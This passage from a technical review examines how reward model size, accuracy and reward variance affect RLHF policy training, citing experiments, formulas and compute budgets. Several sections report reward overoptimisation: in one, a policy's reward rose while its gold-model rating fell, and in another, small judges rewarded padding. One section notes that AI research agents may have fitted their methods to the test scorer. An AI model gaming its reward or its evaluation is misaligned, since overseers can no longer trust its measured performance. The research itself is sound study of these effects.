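|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 responses | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added 0.6 to 1.6 points. It gave better results with four responses per prompt than the smaller one did with 16, so a developer could use the larger one to sample fewer responses.

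The benefit was limited to reasoning. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of general helpfulness from which the researchers had removed the maths and reasoning questions, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one overfitted the noise in the human preference data. They did not test this, but it would fit the weak effect of size on preference accuracy in other studies.

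Better selection also didn't fully carry over to training. The responses that the reward models chose in best-of-N improved much more with N than the trained policy did with the same number of responses per prompt. During training, the reward kept rising long after the policy's maths and coding scores had levelled off. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Larger policies start with higher scores and have less room to improve, which may explain part of the decline.

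Two experiments from 2026 compared a wider range of sizes, in models that reason about images. In both, an ordinary chat model set the reward by comparing the policy's work with a reference solution, so the experiments test how well a model checks reasoning rather than how well it predicts general human preferences.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, taught a 7-billion-parameter policy to decide whether to zoom in on part of an image before answering. If the answer didn't match the reference word for word, a Qwen2.5 chat model judged whether the two meant the same thing, as "tan" and "The countertop is tan" do. With the standard settings, a judging error can lower the reward for a correct answer reached by zooming in from 2.0 to −0.6.

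The reward judge had a harder task in the other experiment, in which Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *DRT*) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to reason in a terse, symbolic style. The judge, a Qwen3 model, compared each response with reasoning steps that GPT-5.1 had written and checked. It counted the matching steps, the matching steps that relied on invented facts, and the useful additional steps.

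The table shows results for both. V* and HRbench-8K test the zooming policy on high-resolution images. The last two columns give the terse policy's average accuracy on five reasoning tests and its average response length.

| Size of judge (parameters) | V* | HRbench-8K | Five reasoning tests | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 163 |
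| 7 or 8 billion | 80.1 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 449 |
| 14 billion | 85.9 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 378 |
| 32 billion | 88.0 | 73.3 | 66.5 | 244 |
| 72 billion | 90.1 | 74.0 | – | – |
| 235 billion | – | – | 67.2 | 207 |

Accuracy on V* keeps rising as the judge grows to 72 billion parameters, while the terse policy's accuracy is almost flat above 14 billion. The two experiments differ less than this suggests, because in both, the largest gain is between the smallest judge and the 14-billion one. On HRbench-8K, going from 14 to 72 billion parameters adds only 1.9 points. V* has 191 questions, so the last 2.1 points there amount to four questions.

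A medium-sized judge is good enough, probably because it has a reference solution and only has to check whether the policy reached the answer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash score the same responses as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the rewards correlated at about 0.94. Policies trained with those two judges scored 67.5 and 66.9, close to the 67.2 in the table.

The judge's size had a clearer effect on output length. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote more than twice as much as the one trained with the 235-billion-parameter judge, and was less accurate. NVIDIA saw the same tendency with a very different kind of reward. Xu and colleagues think that judging whether an extra step is useful is harder than judging whether it is correct, and that small judges therefore reward padding.

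### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its score is above the policy's average and less likely if its score is below. If all the responses that the policy tends to write get nearly the same score, the policy barely changes, even if the scores put them in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect through *reward variance*:

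reward variance = average of (r(response) − average r)²

where both averages are over responses drawn from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently. Since pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy has three possible responses. The table gives their true rewards and the scores from two reward models.

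| Response | Probability | True reward | Accurate model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Sydney" | 79.9% | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| An insult | 0.1% | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The flawed model ranks the insult above "Sydney", so its accuracy is 67%. Their scores cover the same range, but in the accurate model nearly all of that range lies between the insult and the other two responses, and the policy writes the insult only once in a thousand times. The accurate model's reward variance is 0.004, compared with 0.64 for the flawed model.

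To see what this does to training, take the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each response. A higher number makes that response more likely. The first training step changes each number in proportion to

probability × (score − average score)

The average score is 0.982 with the accurate model and −0.599 with the flawed one. The push towards "Canberra" is therefore 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.0036 with the accurate model and 0.2 × 1.599 ≈ 0.32 with the flawed one. When we add up the effects on all three responses, the true reward initially rises about 120 times as fast with the flawed model.

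Razin and colleagues proved a general limit. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

c × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant c depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. In the example the variances differ by a factor of 160, which raises the minimum by a factor of 5.4, and the actual slowdown is much larger.

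Low variance was already known to make the gradient small, and the gradient determines how much each training step changes the policy. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly and training that starts slowly won't soon speed up.

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and a nearly always wrong one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good response much higher than all others, so its mistakes about the others hardly matter. Training time with this model is at most proportional to one divided by the starting probability of that good response, so training is guaranteed to be fast only if the policy already produces it occasionally.

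The theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful, since at almost every level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. It describes the early part of training. If training continues long enough, mistakes in the reward model can lead to overoptimisation, which a more accurate reward model makes less likely. In best-of-N sampling, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

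The theorem assumes exact gradients and the simple kind of policy in the example, but real training estimates gradients from a few sampled responses. The training algorithm also matters. GRPO divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, so a group containing only "Canberra" and "Sydney" would get the same rewards from both models in the example. But dividing by a tiny standard deviation also magnifies any noise in the scores. Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications of their theory hold for GRPO too.

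### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which responses a policy tends to write, so the same reward model can be good for one policy and bad for another. Suppose a second policy answers the question about Australia with "Canberra" 20% of the time, an insult 79.9% of the time and "Sydney" 0.1% of the time. The accurate model's reward variance rises to 0.64, because it gives "Canberra" a much higher reward than the insult, while the flawed model's falls to 0.16. The accurate model is now the better choice for both accuracy and reward variance.

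Razin and colleagues proved that such reversals can be extreme. They constructed two reward models and two groups of policies such that each reward model trains a different group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. All the policies start with the same average true reward, so the difference in speed isn't due to some starting out better than others. This could be one reason why, in experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built from Llama Instruct often failed to improve a Tulu policy despite high benchmark scores.

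To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy from Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They built five proxies from the policy's starting weights, varying the share of training prompts that came with pairs of the policy's own responses. The other prompts came with UltraFeedback responses, which other language models had written. They also made a sixth reward model by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale so that differences in variance wouldn't just reflect different units.

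| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

As predicted, the true reward rose much more slowly with the squeezed gold model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell.

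After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy predicted it best, at 0.94. These correlations are based on only a handful of reward models, and some are negative partly because the experiment deliberately included a perfectly accurate model with artificially low variance. The five ordinary reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters.

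The results show that a reward model's accuracy on other models' responses may not carry over to the policy's own. The proxy trained without any of the policy's responses had the highest accuracy of the five on UltraFeedback but the lowest on the responses it would have to score during policy training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

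Another experiment used four public reward models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The best reward model varied from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. This didn't lead to a higher gold reward because the model was inaccurate, and high variance helps only if a reward model mostly scores better responses higher.

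None of these experiments varied only the reward model's size, so it isn't known whether larger reward models tend to have higher reward variance.

### How well benchmark scores predict the result

Training a policy with every candidate reward model usually takes too much compute, so developers need a test that takes less. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* measured how well pairwise accuracy works as that test. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the rise in gold reward from optimising a policy against the proxy by the rise from optimising it against the gold model. If optimising against the proxy raises the gold reward by 1.5 and optimising against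 the gold model raises it by 2, the proxy delivers 75% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, so accuracy was a useful but imperfect predictor. The conditions were favourable because all ten reward models had the same size and base model and differed only in their labels, whereas published reward models differ in many other ways.

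The random-error model behind regressional Goodhart shows what accuracy should predict. Let s be the gold score's share of the proxy score's variance, and so the fraction of a response's extra proxy score that is real on average. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* calculates the relationship between s and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s) / π

At 75% accuracy, s is 0.5, so half of the extra score is real. That share rises to 79% at 85% accuracy. If noise were the only problem, this ten-point gain in accuracy would make a large difference to a policy.

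Some of the 90 combinations followed this curve and others were far from it. With the gold model trained on unaltered labels, the gold reward hardly fell, however many samples best-of-N used. With the gold model trained with 15% of labels reversed, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as the proxies used with the first gold model.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance also depends on the test pairs. Accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling and a poor response for best-of-N, and on pairs of an excellent and a middling response for PPO, which moves the policy further. Both kinds of pair are hard to arrange in practice, because someone has to know how good the responses are first. Using responses from the policy itself, which the results of Razin and colleagues seem to favour, raised the correlation slightly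 for PPO but lowered it for best-of-N.

Testing more responses per prompt helps a little. With five responses instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Part of the improvement comes from having more data. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons annotators made, extra responses still helped predict best-of-N results but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

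The subject of the pairs also matters, at least for best-of-N. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the maths results, while accuracy on coding pairs had a correlation of only 0.24. For PPO, accuracy on maths pairs barely predicted even the maths results, with a correlation of 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts affect each other during PPO training.

All of these figures rely on a gold model instead of people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with several different reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that did worse with voters.

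The top reward models' scores are so close together that other properties can easily outweigh the differences, so a negative correlation among these models doesn't mean that accuracy hurts. NVIDIA found RewardBench more informative for low-scoring reward models, which usually produced poor policies.

Frick and colleagues also argue that many benchmarks test reward models on the wrong kind of mistakes. The worse response in these benchmarks is often made by altering a good one or changing the prompt, whereas in training a reward model has to compare many attempts by the same policy. The team therefore built the PPE Correctness benchmark with 32 responses from a single language model for each prompt. On its coding questions, many reward models chose worse answers when given more responses to choose from.

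On this benchmark's pairs of correct and incorrect responses, larger reward models scored higher within some families. Athene averaged 69% with 70 billion parameters and 62% with 8 billion, and InternLM2's reward model scored 63% with 20 billion and 60% with 7 billion. Across families, size was a poor predictor of score. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 reward model, with 340 billion parameters, scored 61%, while OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, scored 64%.

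## Should the reward model be as large as the policy?

A reward model doesn't have to match the policy's size. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and improved a policy with 175 billion. But newer experiments suggest that enlarging the reward model can benefit the policy even when the reward model is already bigger than the policy.

### Why InstructGPT used a small reward model

Ouyang and colleagues used the same reward model to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The reward model was almost five times as large as the smallest policy and 29 times smaller than the largest.

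Much of the case against using a 175-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT concerned the value function, a second network that PPO trains alongside the policy. After each token, the value function estimates the reward the finished response will get. PPO uses the difference between this estimate and the actual reward to decide which tokens to make more likely. InstructGPT's value function started from the reward model's weights, so a larger reward model meant a larger value function. Reward models of that size were sometimes unstable in training, which made them a poor starting point for the value function, and PPO would have needed far more compute with two extra networks that large. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

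Many current pipelines have no value function. GRPO uses the average score of a group of responses instead, and online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses, only requires a judgment of which of two responses is better. With either method, the reward model's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so they no longer have to be a good starting point for another network. The compute objection is also weaker, because the reward model only scores finished responses. Instability may be less of a problem now too, since NVIDIA trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade*, and it led to higher chat scores than the smaller ones.

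The remaining reason, that larger reward models didn't produce better policies, is hard to assess because Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for those preliminary experiments. Their main results show that a small reward model can help a much larger policy. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 73.4% of the time over those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

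### Varying both sizes

Raychev and colleagues varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy in the same set of experiments. They chose creative writing, where no program can check the answer. Their data came from Reddit, where users vote on stories written for the same prompt. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of these stories to predict which had more votes. This model was right on 79% of held-out pairs and served as the gold model.

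The gold model then labelled almost 22,000 pairs of stories. The researchers used these to train an answer-only and a thinking version of generative reward models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The policies, also from the Qwen3 family, had 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and learned by online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the reward model picked the better one. A run lasted about 460 steps.

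Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories. The gold model compared samples from different runs, and the results gave each sample an Elo rating, as in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The researchers averaged the five highest ratings in each run to reduce the effect of chance.

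With a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only reward models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630. The gap between the lowest and highest ratings corresponds to a 72% win rate. Making the reward model larger than the policy clearly helped, at least as measured by the gold model.

Doubling the policy's size helped slightly more. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reward model reached 1645, only 15 points above the smaller policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter reward model. The two policies should be almost evenly matched, but the smaller one has half as many parameters to run.

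Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy size, reward model size and type of reward model. For answer-only reward models, doubling the policy's size goes with a rise of 176 points, and doubling the reward model's size with a rise of 136. For thinking reward models, the rises are 119 and 116. The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients for only 16 results, and the gains between sizes are uneven. Increasing the reward model from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 46 points, while increasing it from 8 to 14 billion added 117.

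The results also can't show whether larger policies need larger reward models, because the researchers varied the size of only one model at a time and kept the other at 4 billion parameters. They never trained the 8-billion-parameter policy with a larger reward model, or the smallest policy with a smaller one.

In tests with 12 billion parameters in total, the best way to divide them between the policy and the reward model depended on the type of reward model. With an answer-only reward model, giving 8 billion to the policy scored higher (1645) than giving 8 billion to the reward model (1513). With a thinking reward model, the larger policy scored lower (1402) than the smaller one (1488).

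### More accurate reward models, weaker policies

At every size, the thinking reward model agreed with the gold model on more held-out pairs than the answer-only model. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version from 60.0% to 83.2%, while training it to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model resulted in only 64.7% accuracy.

Yet the answer-only reward model trained the better policy in seven of the eight size combinations. The table shows its lead in Elo points, with 95% intervals for the average of the five best ratings.

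| Policy | Reward model | Lead, five best ratings | Interval | Lead, highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 | −35 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 | 48 to 134 | 113 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 | −2 to 65 | 41 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 | 133 to 214 | 145 |
| 4B | 4B | 141 | 93 to 189 | 135 |
| 4B | 8B | 25 | −18 to 88 | 41 |
| 4B | 14B | 193 | 134 to 257 | 269 |
| 8B | 4B | 243 | 189 to 343 | 302 |

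With the reward model fixed at 4 billion parameters, the lead grows steadily with the policy's size, from −19 to 243 points. There is no such trend when the reward model's size varies. The thinking reward model may have weaknesses that only a more capable policy finds, which would fit the 8-billion-parameter policy's earlier peak when trained with it.

The leads of 24 and 25 points are too small to mean much. The intervals only reflect which comparisons the gold model happened to make. They don't cover the variation between training runs, and each combination had only one run. Ratings also fluctuated within a run, and one policy's rating rose by 128 points in ten steps.

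A second experiment compared versions of a single thinking reward model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers saved the model at several points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version with 82.3%. Both versions reasoned before judging and had learned by the same method, so differences in reasoning or training method can't explain the result.

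A policy can get worse while its reward model rates it more highly. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose by 163 points under the thinking reward model that was training it but fell by 301 under the gold model. On average over the eight combinations, policies trained with thinking reward models ended 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only reward models.

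Raychev and colleagues don't know what causes the reversal, but they offer some possibilities. Reinforcement learning rewarded the thinking models for correct verdicts and not for sound reasoning, so the reasoning may fail on stories unlike those from Reddit. It may also matter where the errors fall. Let Δ be how much the policy has come to favour the better story of a pair over the worse one, compared with the starting policy. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the reward model labels the pair correctly and −log σ(−βΔ) if it doesn't, and the gradients of the two differ by

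β × (gradient of Δ)

Errors do more damage on pairs where this gradient is large, so two reward models that make the same number of errors can push the policy in quite different directions.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a reward model worse at training policies. The answer-only models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the thinking models with reinforcement learning, so the training method could explain the difference. The researchers also tried to reward thinking models for giving the same verdict when the order of the stories was swapped. They doubled the reward for correct verdicts in such cases, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which had also doubled, so the bonus had no effect.

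### How far to trust the gold model

A single gold model produced all these ratings. It is answer-only and from the same family as every reward model and policy in the study, so it and the answer-only reward models may share preferences that people don't have.

As a check on this, a different model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, compared 80 pairs of stories by 4-billion-parameter policies. The stories came from the point in each training run where the gold rating was highest. The policies trained with answer-only reward models won 42 to 38 overall. They lost 17 to 23 when the reward models had 4 billion parameters and won 25 to 15 when the reward models had 14 billion.

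The Elo ratings imply that answer-only would have won about 60 of the 80 (75%) if the second model had shared the gold model's preferences. It won 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%, which excludes 75%. So the advantage of answer-only reward models is either much smaller than the gold ratings suggest or specific to the gold model. The second model also belongs to the Qwen3 family, and no people judged the stories.

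The stories themselves give another reason for doubt. When a 4-billion-parameter answer-only reward model trained a policy of the same size, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. The gold model compares only two stories at a time, so it can't penalise a policy for giving every user the same story.

The outside check compared types of reward model but not sizes, so only the gold model's ratings show a benefit from a larger reward model. Some of that benefit could come from larger models imitating the gold model's quirks better. The size comparisons also used only one KL constraint strength (β = 0.02). In separate runs with a shorter training set, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the highest gold rating from 357 to 1122. Reward models of different sizes might work best at different values of β, which the study didn't test.

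### Does it help if both come from the same family?

The model a reward model is trained from may matter as much as its size. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models that started from Llama Instruct often failed to improve a Tulu policy, while those that started from Tulu usually succeeded.

The mismatched models were closely related. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same raw model, and all 17 reward models in the PPO experiment used the policy's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The researchers left out reward models from unrelated families such as Qwen because using a different tokenizer would have been more complicated.

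The mismatch caused much less trouble in best-of-N sampling, where benchmark scores predicted the results well even though the reward models had varied origins. A reward model from a different lineage from the policy's can therefore identify good responses among those the policy already writes. The trouble seems to arise during training, when the policy changes in response to the reward model's scores.

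A bias that Malik and colleagues found in a separate test might contribute. They compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A Tulu policy might therefore be able to raise its score from a Llama-based reward model by imitating Llama's style, without giving better answers. Low reward variance is another possible cause, but the PPO experiment provides no direct evidence for either explanation.

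Dou and colleagues ran a broader test, using reward models from several families to train four policies with PPO. The table shows the increase in each policy's average score over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Base family | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | InternLM | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2, 20B | InternLM | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
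| Skywork, 8B | Llama | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Skywork, 27B | Gemma | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WorldPM, 72B | Qwen | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| POLAR, 1.8B | InternLM | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| POLAR, 7B | InternLM | 6.7 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The two InternLM2 reward models worked best with the InternLM policy, which fits the family explanation, but the results for the other reward models don't. The Llama-based Skywork model helped the small Qwen policy more than the Llama policy, and the Qwen-based WorldPM model helped the InternLM policy most. The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR starts from InternLM but helped the Llama policy most.

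A shared family is therefore not necessary, and any advantage it brings is small enough that other differences can hide it. Malik and colleagues may have found a stronger effect because their reward models were otherwise more alike, or because of something specific to Llama Instruct and Tulu.

### Training a strong reward model on weak labels

As policies improve, people may become unable to judge their responses reliably. A larger reward model might help if it can learn from imperfect labels and end up more accurate than whoever provided them. In 2023, an OpenAI team studied this with small models in the place of people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the share of the gap in performance that the larger model recovered:

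gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 65% and the ceiling is 75%, a student with 66% accuracy has recovered 10% of the gap.

On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students trained on a smaller teacher's labels usually recovered about 10% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy they could reach with ground-truth labels. They almost never recovered more than 20%, even when the teacher was only moderately smaller. On ordinary language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. When the difference in size was large, the student's accuracy on the reward modelling task rose at first, then fell before the end of the training data because the student began to copy the teacher's mistakes.

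Burns and colleagues improved the result by first training the student to predict the text of the responses, both good and bad, without any preference labels. This recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap. Also stopping the training at the best moment brought the total to 30% to 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a developer in this position wouldn't have. They also tried a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next, which helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models.

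Newer results are more encouraging. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models on six public helpfulness or harmlessness datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used labels from 1-billion-parameter Llama and 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to train 8-billion-parameter models from the same family. With plain training on these weak labels, the larger Llama models recovered between 32% and all of the gap between the weak models and the ceiling on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and in some cases exceeded the ceiling.

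These percentages can mislead when the gap is small. On three of the six datasets, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on correct labels beat its 1.7-billion-parameter teacher by less than half a point, so there was almost nothing to recover. The students were on average 1.2 points more accurate than their teachers across both model families and all six datasets.

The paper's title refers to tests on datasets the students weren't trained on, where they were on average 6.4 points less accurate than models trained with correct labels for the test dataset. Only about 1.2 of those points came from mistakes in the weak teacher's labels. The other 5.2 came from the mismatch between datasets, since they remained when the student learned from correct labels on its own dataset.

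The larger student models were also more accurate than their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on a different dataset, with an average gain of 2.4 points across all 24. That is twice the average gain on held-out pairs from the training dataset, so a comparison on those pairs may understate the benefit of a larger reward model.

Le and colleagues propose ANCHOR, which discourages the student from changing too much by penalizing, in the loss, the squared difference between its hidden states and those of the original model. When Llama students learned from weak labels on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR raised their lead over the teacher from 1.7 to 3.6 points on HelpSteer3 and from 1.5 to 8.2 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. But even with ANCHOR, the Qwen student trained on the same dataset ended up 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data.

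In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled chat preferences for one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the small model's performance and that of the large model trained on correct labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

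One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, first uses the larger model, before any training, to predict the preference in each pair. It then estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based on the small model's confidence and whether the larger model's prediction matches the label. It combines the two models' predictions into a new label using Bayes' rule. The larger model trains on these new labels, and the process repeats twice.

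The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have fitted their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on maths and coding problems. But when the researchers tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's preference data, the score improved by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They found that the model's untrained opinions were too weak to correct many labels, although they had only asked it for an immediate A or B.

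### Small reward models for large policies

None of these weak-to-strong experiments used the resulting reward models to train a policy. A policy can improve with a weaker reward model, because judging a response is often easier than writing one, and even a rough signal can make good responses more likely.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) is an early example of using a reward model smaller than the policy. A small model estimates a reward for each token, and the larger policy learns only from the most important tokens. A model with 410 million parameters improved a policy with 6.9 billion, about 17 times its size. Results with a 1.4-billion-parameter model were 9.2% better than with a 70-million-parameter model, but only 1.8% better than with the 410-million-parameter one. Most of the 9.2% gain was therefore reached with a model far smaller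 than the policy.

Gao et al. and Hou et al. both found that larger policies usually gain less from reward models. This is probably because larger policies have less room to improve, rather than because their reward models are too small. When Hou et al. used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, the gains still shrank as the policy grew.

The results for Qwen policies in Dou and colleagues' table support the same conclusion. All five conventional reward models helped the 32-billion-parameter policy less than the 7-billion-parameter one. The benefit from WorldPM, the largest reward model at 72 billion parameters, was about a third smaller for the larger policy, a slightly bigger drop than for the two Skywork models. If the reward model's size were the limit, WorldPM's benefit should have dropped the least.

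POLAR's 7-billion-parameter version improved both Qwen policies by 6.0 points, and even the 1.8-billion-parameter version improved the larger policy more than WorldPM did. But POLAR needs reference answers, so some of what the policy learned may have come from the person or model that wrote them. This suggests a developer with a strong source of reference answers can use a much smaller reward model.

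A small model trained with reinforcement learning can also provide the reward for a larger policy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a small model this way, then compares the probability it gives each response before and after training. The log ratio of the two probabilities, the same quantity as DPO's implicit reward, becomes the training signal for the larger policy's own responses. On R1-Distill-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this gave better results than direct reinforcement learning for the same number of steps, and it took less time. The small model didn't need to be better than the larger one, because the larger one learned from how the small model had changed, not from the quality of its answers. However, a small model saved after 300 training steps gave a weaker signal than versions saved after 900 or more.

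## What does a larger reward model cost, and what are the alternatives?

Developers train a reward model once, keep it in GPU memory while the policy trains, and run it on every response the policy samples. The compute and memory these steps need grow with the number of parameters. A large scalar reward model is still often practical, because it scores responses faster than the policy can write them. A large model that reasons in writing before each verdict can use more compute than the rest of the training. Developers can also combine several small reward models, or call a large judge only for difficult pairs, but neither helps with mistakes that all the models share.

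### Training and storage

A language model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Training takes about 6, because it adds a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights and needs twice as much computation as the forward pass.

NVIDIA trained its reward models for *Nemotron-Cascade* on 82,000 pairs of responses. If each response and its prompt total 1,000 tokens, one training pass takes 6.9 × 10¹⁸ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.1 × 10¹⁹ for a 72-billion-parameter one. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic speed for data-centre hardware, would need about 5 hours for the smaller model and 49 for the larger. Both runs are cheap compared with a contract for human labels.

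Memory is a bigger obstacle. Training with the usual optimiser means storing gradients and running averages as well as weights, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the smaller model and 1,150 GB for the larger one. A finished reward model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, which comes to 14 GB and 144 GB. The smaller model therefore fits on one 80 GB GPU, while the larger one needs at least two.

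Training an 8-billion-parameter policy takes about 128 GB of memory for weights and optimiser, and the frozen copy that the KL penalty requires adds 16 GB. The 72-billion-parameter reward model adds another 144 GB, which doubles the total to 288 GB.

### The budget for one training step

Suppose this policy generates eight responses of 2,000 tokens to each of 128 prompts, for a total of 1,024 responses and about 2 million tokens. The table excludes the prompts and the extra compute that attention needs over long texts.

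| Part of the step | Operations (× 10¹⁶) |
|---|---|
| The policy writes the responses | 3.3 |
| The frozen copy computes their probabilities | 3.3 |
| The policy trains on the responses | 9.8 |
| A 7-billion scalar reward model scores them | 2.9 |
| A 72-billion scalar reward model scores them | 29.5 |

Scoring accounts for 15% of the operations in a step with the smaller reward model and 64% with the larger one, so the whole step takes 2.4 times as many operations with the larger model. Over 500 steps, scoring takes about 10 GPU-hours with the smaller model and 102 with the larger one. Under these assumptions, 240 steps of scoring take as much computation as training the reward model, whatever its size.

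### Why scoring is faster than generation

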